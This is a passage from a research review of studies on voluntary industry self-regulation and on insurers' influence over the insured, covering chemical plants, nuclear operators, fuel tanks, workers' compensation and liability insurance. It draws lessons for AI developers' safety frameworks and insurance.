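Companies choose whether to join a voluntary safety programme, so researchers cannot assign membership at random. The next best method is to compare members with similar non-members over several years. Researchers have done this for chemical plants, workplaces with a safety certificate, factories that promised to police themselves, and banks that pledged to cut emissions.

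Many of these studies use matching, difference-in-differences or both. In matching, researchers pair each member with a non-member that was similar beforehand in, for example, size, industry and past injuries. In difference-in-differences, they compare how much each group changed. But researchers can match companies only on recorded traits, which don't include how seriously a plant manager takes safety.

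### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

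The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets, much as AI developers do in their frontier safety frameworks. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

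American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, which let King and Lenox follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox had predicted this, because a dirty company has more to gain from the reassurance that membership offers and from other members' advice.

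After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself, membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left after the first year. They are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 because non-members sped up, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined, or that members may have reported their emissions more fully.

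*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with selection by using instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no other effect on the outcome. An earlier version of the paper gives an example. If Dow Chemical comes under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana is therefore better evidence of the programme's own effect.

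Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year at the time, so the increase offset between three and four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, put the average effect between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. The method also assumes that what a company such as Dow learns at a plant in New Jersey does not help it reduce pollution in Louisiana. If it does help, the programme's true effect is worse than the estimate.

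Membership could raise pollution if it relieved companies of outside pressure, and there is some evidence that it did relieve that pressure. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after Responsible Care began, so members got at least some of the protection they wanted without having to pollute less.

### Fewer accidents but more pollution

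The same two economists also studied accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, counting those that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

Members had more accidents than non-members, so the result depends on an estimate of how many they would have had without the programme. To make that estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed an instrument. Firms that already had to install equipment to control certain air pollutants could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, so they joined more readily. The equipment should have little effect on whether a plant explodes, although a company that rebuilds a plant to meet the air rules may also make it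 safer. The table gives figures from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All serious accidents | Process accidents and those linked to breaches of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, model's estimate with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members, model's estimate without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 |

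The bottom row cannot be right, because the accidents in the last column are a subset of all serious accidents (212 of 304) and so cannot be more frequent than the total. Both estimated effects are also statistically significant only by a loose standard, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant even by that standard. A second calculation, based on matching, gives a fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Adding this to the members' actual rate gives the rate expected without the programme, and the fall is roughly 30% of that rate, which is much more plausible. There is decent evidence that Responsible Care prevented some accidents, but the 69% estimate is probably too high.

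A programme can prevent accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion immediately costs the company money through damage, liability and higher insurance premiums, whereas many of the pollutants in the government's register were legal to emit. Preventing accidents is also cheaper than cutting emissions, which usually requires new equipment. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that much of accident prevention is a matter of management attention, which the programme encouraged through self-audits, the chief executive's signature and regional meetings where the heads of leading firms put pressure on laggards. Workers also have their own reasons to cooperate. The programme therefore seems to have worked where it drew companies' attention to something already in their interest.

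### Outside certification

King and Lenox hoped that independent checks would let Responsible Care achieve its promise. From 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors examine their headquarters and some of their plants, and to renew their certificates every three years. Government rules already covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

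Certification made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. The published version of that paper (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though serious accidents are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement.

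The most likely reason is that the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and a company can have an excellent system but modest goals. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured the pollution itself.

### A workplace safety certificate

Certificates for management systems can still be useful, however. OHSAS 18001, an international standard for health and safety at work, also required procedures rather than results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury statistics. It found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced the number of cases by another 20%.

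Suppose a typical workplace has ten injuries a year and a future certificate holder has eight. If certification cuts the eight by a fifth, to 6.4, the gap between the two workplaces grows to 3.6 injuries, but certification caused only 1.6 of that. The cause doesn't matter to a customer choosing a supplier, since the certified workplace is safer either way. But a government considering making certification compulsory needs to know it, because only the reduction of 1.6 could carry over to other workplaces.

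Even the 1.6 might not carry over to Responsible Care. Toffel explained the method in *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, a report by BSI, which is itself a certification body. The researchers matched each of roughly 300 certified workplaces with a similar uncertified one and compared several years before certification with several years after. But all the certified workplaces had chosen to apply, and some may have hired a new safety manager in the same year. Responsible Care's members had to get certified and had already been under codes for 15 years, so there was less reason to expect a change. Employers also record their own injuries, and those with a certificate to protect may record fewer.

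### Promises to self-police

If companies respond better when they volunteer than when they are compelled, their reasons for making a commitment should matter. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied this at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law, and the researchers examined which of them followed through.

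Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. A company that signs to escape a penalty has achieved its aim once it signs. Frequent inspection gives it a reason to keep complying and assures it that its competitors are not saving money by cheating. Short and Toffel emphasise that self-regulation draws on managers' sense that they ought to comply, which a threat can crowd out. A more mundane explanation is that regulators threaten companies that are already in trouble, and such companies are worse at keeping promises.

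Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through, which gives some support to the more mundane explanation. Boudreau found something similar in Bangladesh, where enforcement helped most in factories that were already well run. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is a useful addition to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

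### Banks' net-zero pledges

Many banks have pledged to cut the emissions they finance to net zero, but nobody inspects their loans to see whether they are doing it. Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used official records of lending in Europe to find out what changed.

As with Responsible Care, the companies most open to criticism were more likely to join. These were the largest banks and those with the most loans to polluting industries. Making a pledge soon improved a bank's rating for environmental and social responsibility. An earlier version of the paper by Sastry and colleagues shows why the comparison group matters. Banks with pledges could truthfully have advertised that they had cut lending to the industries they had named as priorities, but they had not cut it any more than other banks had.

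Pledges also did not lead banks to finance more renewable energy. The researchers then tested bankers' common claim that they can achieve more by keeping a polluting customer and persuading it to change. Companies that borrowed from banks with pledges were no more likely than others to set targets for cutting emissions, and their verified emissions did not fall by more. The data rule out even moderate effects. Still, the pledges extend decades ahead, and a bank might yet act on one. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on climate action* reports that members of the banks' alliance have since voted to relax their rules on alignment with the Paris climate agreement.

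### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

Supporters of self-regulation most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, when a presidential panel recommended a body of this kind. They faced a more acute form of the chemical companies' problem, because another accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry.

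INPO sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams include experienced engineers on loan from other operators, but INPO decides what the report says. It gives each plant a numerical grade and shows the grades to the chief executives of the member companies, but not to the public. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face peers who know how it is run. If a plant does not improve, INPO goes to the company's board, and its pressure has led to changes of leadership and can lead to a shutdown, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some members resisted during the first five years, and INPO had more authority after the dispute.

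A plant's grade also affects the price and extent of its insurance. The insurer can rely on INPO's inspection, which uses better engineers than an insurer could easily hire. A poor grade costs the operator money straight away, whether or not there is an accident. INPO's defenders do not estimate how much the premiums matter compared with embarrassment and the regulator.

The regulator probably matters a great deal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every reactor and can close one. INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a troubled plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study is the standard account of INPO, concluded that it had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". As King and Lenox recount, Rees also noted that INPO had fewer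 members than Responsible Care and that government regulation kept INPO's members from competing hard with each other.

Rees may well be right, but nobody can test the claim the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, because every American operator was in the programme and there are no non-members to compare them with. Much else also changed after Three Mile Island. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own lobby group, NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to INPO, the NRC, a change in the NRC's methods and the operators' safety culture, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

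A record like this can be very misleading. The chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. If every company had joined Responsible Care in 1989, the programme would have seemed to cause that fall, and nobody could have shown that members were improving no faster than before while non-members overtook them. Comparing the plants INPO graded well with those it graded badly would help a little, but INPO keeps the grades confidential. Much of the testimony in INPO's favour also comes from people who ran it, such as Ellis, its former chief executive.

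The case is still good evidence that INPO's inspections had consequences, though weaker evidence about how many accidents they prevented. INPO's own assessment led to a shutdown that cost an operator a lot of money. The record of Responsible Care's early years shows no comparable decision, and the association expelled nobody in that period.

### How far AI developers fit the pattern

Where voluntary programmes seem to have improved safety, the company usually had its own reasons to want the improvement, as with chemical accidents, workplace injuries and reactor failures. Companies had much less reason of their own to reduce legal pollution or refuse loans to profitable customers. AI developers face both kinds of risk. A developer loses directly if somebody steals its model or if its agent deletes a customer's files, so a private standard has a good chance of making it more careful about those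 risks. If a stranger uses the model to help make a weapon, most of the loss falls on other people. The chemical studies suggest that a voluntary standard will do least to prevent this kind of harm, which frontier safety frameworks mainly exist to prevent.

AI developers share a reputation, as the nuclear operators did, and a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for all. There are only about a dozen developers, so they can watch each other. But a shared reputation also gives an industry a reason to improve its image, and the chemical companies protected theirs without reducing pollution.

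The most serious difference between AI developers and INPO's members is that AI developers compete for the same customers. A nuclear operator lost little by lending its best engineers to another operator, but AI developers would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. An institute with its own permanent staff could avoid this problem if developers paid for it jointly and could not withdraw over a bad grade. It might still struggle to punish developers, because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other. King and Lenox saw the same constraint in the chemical industry.

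Outside inspection seems to help only when inspectors examine the work itself and their findings reach somebody with power over the company. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* adds that effective programmes are backed by a threat from campaigners or the government. Audit reports under the White House accord do not go beyond the company's own board, but INPO also sends its findings to other chief executives and, when the problems are bad enough, to the NRC. California's penalties for ignoring a published framework provide some threat, but a much smaller one than the loss of a reactor's licence.

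Short and Toffel also found that the companies most likely to keep a promise to police themselves were those that had obeyed the law before. If AI developers are similar, a voluntary standard will work best at the companies that need it least, and a developer that often misses its own deadlines will probably miss the standard's too unless someone keeps checking.

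## Accident and loss statistics on whether insurance makes the insured more careful

Researchers can compare accidents before and after a state changes its insurance rules to see whether insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. The results differ. Fuel tanks leaked less after owners in one American state had to buy insurance priced by risk, but a study of compulsory car insurance concluded that it led to more road deaths.

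### Fuel tanks in Michigan and its neighbours

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel tanks rust and leak into the groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up, either with a private policy worth at least $1 million per leak or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds, financed mainly by a fuel tax. These funds typically charged owners about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

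*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Selection is a smaller problem than in most insurance studies because nearly all owners used the subsidised state fund while it existed, and nearly all of those in Michigan lost it on the same day.

The private insurers based their premiums on things they could check. One large insurer's yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10% to 20%. Over 30 years, the premium savings from a double-walled tank were worth more than $5,300, while the tank cost at most about $3,000 extra. The state funds did not reduce an owner's fee for having a better tank.

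| State | Insurance from mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because owners had until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against rust or close them. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, and the difference equals 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided 3,000 to 4,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. If Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, rather than by the same amount, the number of leaks avoided is closer to 2,000.

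Michigan also started with older tanks, so the federal deadline might have reduced its leaks by more than its neighbours' even without the change in insurance. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Michigan did slightly better than catch up with Illinois. Among sites that stayed open throughout, leaks per 100 sites fell from 8.1 to 3.5 in Michigan and from 6.3 to 3.7 in Illinois.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from these surviving sites, which cut their number of tanks by 16%. The other half came from sites that closed. Roughly the same share of sites closed in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more.

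Owners whose premiums would rise after a leak had a reason to hide one. But hiding a leak was risky because the fine was $11,000 a day, regulators required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers of a site normally tested the soil.

The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it cannot show whether insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. Its results are therefore consistent with Abraham and Schwarcz's view that insurers mostly restore the care that insurance takes away. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the analysis in the nine other states that closed their funds between 1996 and 2007 before drawing firm conclusions for policy.

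*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) comes closer to a comparison with no insurance. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas firms to buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Until then, bankruptcy had capped a small driller's loss from a spill, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record. Small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell, with most of the lost production going to larger firms with better records.

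The AI developer with only $500 million to lose in the earlier example is in the same situation, and Ben-Shahar and Logue would predict this result. Some of the improvement may have come from risky firms drilling less, though, rather than drilling more carefully. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) make a similar case for fuel tanks. They argue that insurance can succeed where fines and government orders have failed, because small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt and firms ignore orders to take precautions.

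### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

American employers buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured workers whether or not the employer was at fault. Many employers' premiums depend partly on their own past claims, a practice called experience rating. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that deaths at work would rise by more than 20% without this insurance. They argue that more generous benefits raise premiums, and that employers' resulting incentive to prevent accidents outweighs any moral hazard.

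Employers can hardly hide a death, so false reporting is a minor concern here. But Viscusi and Moore inferred the effect from how death rates varied with benefits in data from around 1982, without observing a change in the rules, and then extended the pattern to a country with no benefits. That is a large extrapolation, and places with generous benefits may also have had stricter safety inspectors.

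Later studies measured the effect of experience rating directly. The Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California (WCIRB) compared employers that had just become subject to experience rating with unrated employers of similar size in the same industries. Three years after their first adjusted premium, the newly rated employers' claims had fallen by 17% more. Neuhauser (2012) estimated that extending experience rating to more small employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%.

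Neuhauser also found that insurers rarely adjust small employers' premiums based on past claims unless the law requires it. An employer with one recent $10,000 claim paid about 16% above the standard premium if the rules required experience rating, but only about 0.5% above it if they did not. Insurers may therefore not reward safety unless they are required to.

Claims can fall without injuries falling. *Experience rating*, a page by the campaign group Injured Workers Online, argues that experience rating gives employers a financial incentive to suppress claims and pass dangerous jobs to temporary agencies. *Experience rating* by IWH, a Canadian research institute, summarises a study that found under-claiming to be common in British Columbia, though workers can fail to claim for reasons unrelated to premiums.

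The same province introduced experience rating in 1986. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) found that claims then fell for injuries that needed only medical care or a short absence, while the cost of most types of claim did not change. Minor injuries are the easiest to leave unreported, so suppressing claims would produce this pattern, but so might cheap precautions that mainly prevent minor injuries. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating goes with fewer and less severe injuries.

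From 2015, China's regulator increased the car insurance penalty for past claims, region by region. A driver with one claim in the previous year now paid 15% more than a driver with none, up from 10%. Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, used more than seven million policies to compare regions before and after the change. Claims for damage to other people fell by 28%. Drivers have little control over whether these claims are reported, because the victim wants to be paid, so most of the drop probably came from fewer accidents rather than less reporting.

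Claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 52%. If accidents of this kind also fell by 28%, the remaining 24 points, or 46% of the fall in claims, came from accidents that still happened but where drivers paid for the damage themselves. Both sides of the argument about workers' compensation may therefore be right. On that assumption, an insurer or regulator that counted only these easily hidden claims would have thought the policy nearly twice as effective at preventing accidents as it was.

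Insurers can also charge for dangerous conduct instead of past claims. In 2011 the city of Shenzhen tied premiums more closely to past claims and, seven months later, added surcharges for traffic offences, such as 30% for drunk driving. Dionne and Liu (2017), in *Effects of Insurance Incentives on Road Safety*, compared Shenzhen with a nearby city that had made neither change. The surcharges for offences significantly reduced claims, but the closer tie to past claims had no significant effect.

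The first change was mild for most drivers, so the comparison was uneven. The study also covers only customers who stayed with one insurer for at least three years, about a quarter of the original sample. Still, pricing by conduct has an advantage, because a driver cannot lower the surcharge by not reporting an accident. It also depended on the police to record offences.

### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

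Most American states made car insurance compulsory at different times between 1970 and 1997. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) used these laws to test whether people drive less carefully once they have insurance. A new law makes some drivers buy insurance for reasons unrelated to how they drive, so the laws could serve as an instrumental variable, as in the chemical studies.

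According to an earlier version of the study, compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Each point of that reduction increased road deaths by about 2%. Cohen and Dehejia attribute the increase to moral hazard, since an insured driver has less to lose from causing a crash and the insurer cannot see how fast the customer drives.

The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimate is probably too large. One percentage point of drivers would normally cause about 1% of deaths, so to add another 2% they would have to become three times as dangerous once insured. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers may be riskier than average to begin with. But even if they were already three times as dangerous as other drivers, insurance would have to increase the deaths they cause by two thirds, which is a lot for people who are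 also risking their own lives.

The compulsory insurance laws themselves also had no clear effect on deaths. The main estimate was a small fall that could easily be due to chance. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully to avoid being caught. If so, insurance made some drivers less careful, but the laws may not have increased deaths overall.

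Cohen and Dehejia provide more direct evidence on liability. By 1975, sixteen states had adopted no-fault systems, which limit a victim's right to sue the driver who caused the crash. They estimate that these limits increased traffic deaths by about 6%. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covers 1982 to 1994, also links no-fault systems to more fatal accidents. However, several older studies found no effect, and one found the opposite.

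Newer work mostly suggests that car insurance creates some moral hazard, though less than Cohen and Dehejia's estimate implies. *On the Road Again* studied 48 states from 1982 to 2006 and found that raising the minimum cover by 1% was associated with about 0.1% more deaths. Only ten states raised their minimums in that period, so the estimate rests on few changes. The same article describes Weisburd's study of Israeli drivers, in which insurance that cut a driver's cost of an accident by $100 raised accidents by about 10%. It also describes a French study that found no significant moral hazard.

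### What would have to be true of AI developers

The tank insurers could set sensible prices because leaks were frequent and followed a pattern. In Michigan, tanks more than 20 years old or of unknown age accounted for 64% of leaks. An insurer could build similar records for false statements by AI models, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy or falsely accuses a named person of a crime. These errors are common, and a tester can look for thousands more in a day. But the records would go out of date quickly, because a developer may replace a model within months and the new one may make different mistakes, whereas steel tanks rust in much the same way for decades. An insurer would start with no loss records for catastrophes.

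An insurer can see whether a tank has a second wall, and engineers know that a second wall nearly eliminates the risk from rust. An insurer could measure how a safeguard affects a model's false statements by asking the model the same questions before and after the developer adds it. It could also check that a developer screens requests for help with biological weapons, and pay experts to try to get past the screening. But without records of actual attacks, any discount for the screening would be partly a guess.

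The discount also has to exceed the cost of the precaution, as it did for double-walled tanks. Delaying its best model by a month could cost a developer more than its whole premium, and no discount can exceed the premium. Discounts are more likely to encourage cheaper precautions, such as better filters or more thorough testing for false statements.

If premiums for insurance against false statements were based on past claims, a developer could save money by settling complaints itself instead of filing claims, as Chinese drivers did when they paid for their own repairs. Basing premiums on an outside tester's results would avoid this. Catastrophes have no past claims, so an insurer would have to base premiums on the developer's conduct, as in Shenzhen. It would need something like the police records used there, which mandatory incident reports might provide.

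Finally, the loss has to reach the company that can prevent it. The average tank clean-up cost $125,000 and the minimum policy was $1 million, so insurers paid nearly all the cost of a typical leak, and owners could hardly deny that the tank was theirs. When a chatbot makes a false statement, the victim usually knows which product made it, but the business that runs the chatbot may have to pay instead of the developer that built the model. The developer would then be under pressure only if its business customers switched to more accurate models to lower their premiums. A catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would cover, and if a third party used the model to help cause it, victims might struggle to prove the developer's part in it.

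A developer buying liability insurance for the first time also differs from Michigan's tank owners, who already had insurance and began paying a price that reflected their risk. For false statements, a rich developer is more like a newly insured driver, and insurance at a flat price may make it less careful. Almost any developer is like a small Texas driller when it comes to catastrophes, so compulsory insurance could do more good in those cases, but only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones before anything goes wrong.

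## Interviews and documents on what insurers ask of those they cover

Fuel tank leaks fell in Michigan after insurers began to price coverage by risk, but accident records seldom show what insurers did or why. An insurer saves money when its customers cause less harm, but also when they cause the same harm and win more of the lawsuits. Researchers have tried to learn which of these insurers work towards by interviewing underwriters, attending industry conferences and reading policies and manuals. They have studied insurance for employers, company directors, police forces and businesses targeted by hackers.

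### What this kind of evidence can prove

Interviews are sometimes the only way to find out what insurers do. American insurers do not publish what they charge to cover a company's directors, for example, so Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, relied on interviews with people in the business. They accept that such research cannot show conclusively how common a practice is. If several underwriters independently describe the same practice, it almost certainly exists, but the share of insurers that follow it could be 5% or 80%.

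Contracts are stronger evidence because they record what an insurer has agreed to pay for and on what conditions. They do not show whether the insurer enforces those conditions.

People in the insurance business adjust what they say to their audience. At a conference for customers, they have reason to exaggerate how much they help. KPBS (2016) reported that police insurers tend to understate their help, partly because they do not want to seem to dictate to the police. Neither interviews nor contracts can show how the same customers would have behaved without insurance.

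### Insurance against employees' lawsuits

Employment practices liability insurance (EPLI) pays an employer's costs when workers sue over discrimination, harassment or dismissal. Five insurers sold it in 1991, and more than 55 did two decades later. *Legal Intermediaries* (Talesh, 2015) is the fullest study of what these insurers tell employers. Talesh asked 43 people in the business for formal, recorded interviews, and the vast majority declined. Many were willing to talk informally, so Talesh went to four national conferences over two years and held 29 conversations of between five and 30 minutes. Each conference drew about 45 to 65 insurers, brokers, lawyers and consultants. Talesh also analysed four webinars, three industry guides, three insurers' manuals on preventing losses, and the policies themselves.

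Employers who buy the insurance can also make unlimited free calls to a lawyer whom the insurer chooses and pays. An employer might ask whether it has to offer training on sexual harassment, or what to do about an employee who says she missed a promotion because of her ethnicity. Insurers also supply more than 200 model policies, forms and checklists, run online training, and often check whether an employer's written policies comply with the law. On some insurers' websites, an employer can assemble a staff handbook by dragging in the provisions it wants. Employers repeatedly hear from speakers and read in manuals that they should keep written records of complaints and of problems with individual employees.

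Some of this probably helps workers. A manager who phones a lawyer before dismissing somebody may learn that the dismissal would be illegal, and Talesh accepts that the phone lines and checks could increase compliance. The ready-made handbook is more worrying because an employer can get a full set of policies without anyone at the company thinking about how to apply them, which makes decoupling easy.

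Speakers at conference sessions and webinars nearly always said first that the law was vague and changing, then that lawsuits were common and ruinous, and finally that insurance and its services would reduce the danger. One told the audience, "I wouldn't let my daughter run a lemonade stand without EPLI." A workbook from an underwriters' association repeated an estimate that three in five businesses would face an employment lawsuit within five years. These warnings resemble those that Edelman and her colleagues found in personnel journals, but Talesh did not check them against court cases. The EPLI study therefore shows that insurers stress the threat of lawsuits, but it does not establish whether they exaggerate it.

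Talesh's main finding is that insurers recast discrimination law as a risk of being sued. One example is their advice on performance improvement plans, which tell struggling employees what is wrong, what to change and what will happen if they don't. Conference speakers discouraged employers from giving a plan to anyone they might dismiss, especially anyone who had already complained about the company. One speaker said that 80% of people who get a plan end up losing their jobs, and that jurors see the plan as a set-up. This advice may help employers win lawsuits, but it deprives employees of a warning and a chance to improve, even if that chance is often slim.

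The advice on supervisors could do more damage. Employers are liable in principle for harassment by supervisors, and in *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) the US Supreme Court limited that term to people who can make decisions such as hiring, firing or promoting the victim. EPLI consultants and lawyers then advised employers to have few supervisors, to use the title sparingly, and not to send many employees on training that might make them look like supervisors. As a result, people who direct others' daily work might never get the kind of harassment training that preceded gains for white women in Dobbin and Kalev's records.

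Talesh's firmest evidence comes from the contracts. Courts can award punitive damages to punish an employer for gross misconduct, in addition to compensating the worker. About 25 states prohibit insurance for punitive damages or for intentional wrongdoing. Most EPLI insurers cover punitive damages anyway, often through a clause that applies the law of the state most favourable to coverage. Large companies can buy a separate policy in Bermuda. An employer with such a policy escapes most of the punishment, although its premiums may rise afterwards.

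None of this shows whether EPLI increased or reduced discrimination. Talesh acknowledges having no data on how employers behaved after buying the insurance or whether they followed the advice. Talesh also does not think that insurers want to weaken the law, since insurers believe their services build healthier workplaces.

Insurers gain financially when employers don't discriminate, since even a nuisance suit can cost $25,000 or more to defend, according to one of the industry guides. But premiums depend on past claims, and an employer can also reduce its claims by keeping better files on the people it dismisses. To the insurer, that employer may look much like one that has stopped discriminating. *A New Institutional Theory of Insurance* (Talesh, 2015) argues that insurers' understanding of the law also influences courts and legislatures, as Edelman argued employers' understanding does.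 If so, keeping files for legal defence could gradually come to count as treating employees fairly.

### Insurance for company directors

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, and nearly all American public companies buy it. Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people between late 2004 and early 2006. About half were underwriters, from 14 insurance companies, and the rest included brokers, actuaries, lawyers and the managers who buy cover for their companies. The researchers found them through industry leaders and then referrals, so the sample was not random, but it probably still represented the market fairly. The market was small, and two insurers, AIG and Chubb, collected more than half of the premiums for primary cover.

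The underwriters said in interviews that they examined how a company was run before setting a price. They cared more about its "culture" and "character" than about the formal structures that scholars usually study. Unlike many judges in the employment cases, these underwriters, who stood to lose money, did not take a company's formal structures as proof that it was well run.

After selling the policy, however, the insurers neither monitored the company nor controlled its legal costs when shareholders sued, according to Baker and Griffith's companion article, *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). Any pressure to improve governance therefore had to come from the price of the policy. The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D & O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006) objects that a company's size and industry almost always affect the price more than its governance does, and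 that the price differences are too small to change anyone's behaviour. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on Baker and Griffith's later book, summarises their finding as that premiums do not vary with risk at all. Underwriters may well try to charge badly run companies more but be unable to do so.

Baker and Griffith partly blame the managers, who choose the insurance, pay for it with the company's money and do not want supervision. An industry reply in Insurance Journal (2007) agreed that insurers ask for almost nothing but blamed the market, because an insurer that makes demands loses the customer if ten competitors will give the same discount without them. The reply added that everybody knows what a sprinkler does, whereas a company can follow every rule of good governance and still get sued. The two explanations are compatible, since a demanding insurer loses customers to competitors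 only because the people choosing the policy dislike demands.

Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, argues that insurers still ignore even terrible governance because they can recover their losses from the same customer in later years, and proposes making companies change insurers regularly. Miazad (2024) found a possible exception in interviews with industry experts, who said that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers were beginning to monitor how companies manage climate risk. Miazad attributes this to the fact that climate change threatens the insurance industry's own finances, while ordinary bad management does not.

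### Insurance for police forces

Police insurers appear to involve themselves most in how their clients work. Most small and mid-sized American towns buy insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct, while the largest cities usually pay their own claims. The law professor John Rappaport interviewed people in this business and summarised the results in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Insurers help departments write policies on matters such as the use of force and strip searches. They subsidise training on simulators and give departments a financial reason to seek accreditation. One insurer said she sent people incognito to bars where officers drink, to listen to the gossip.

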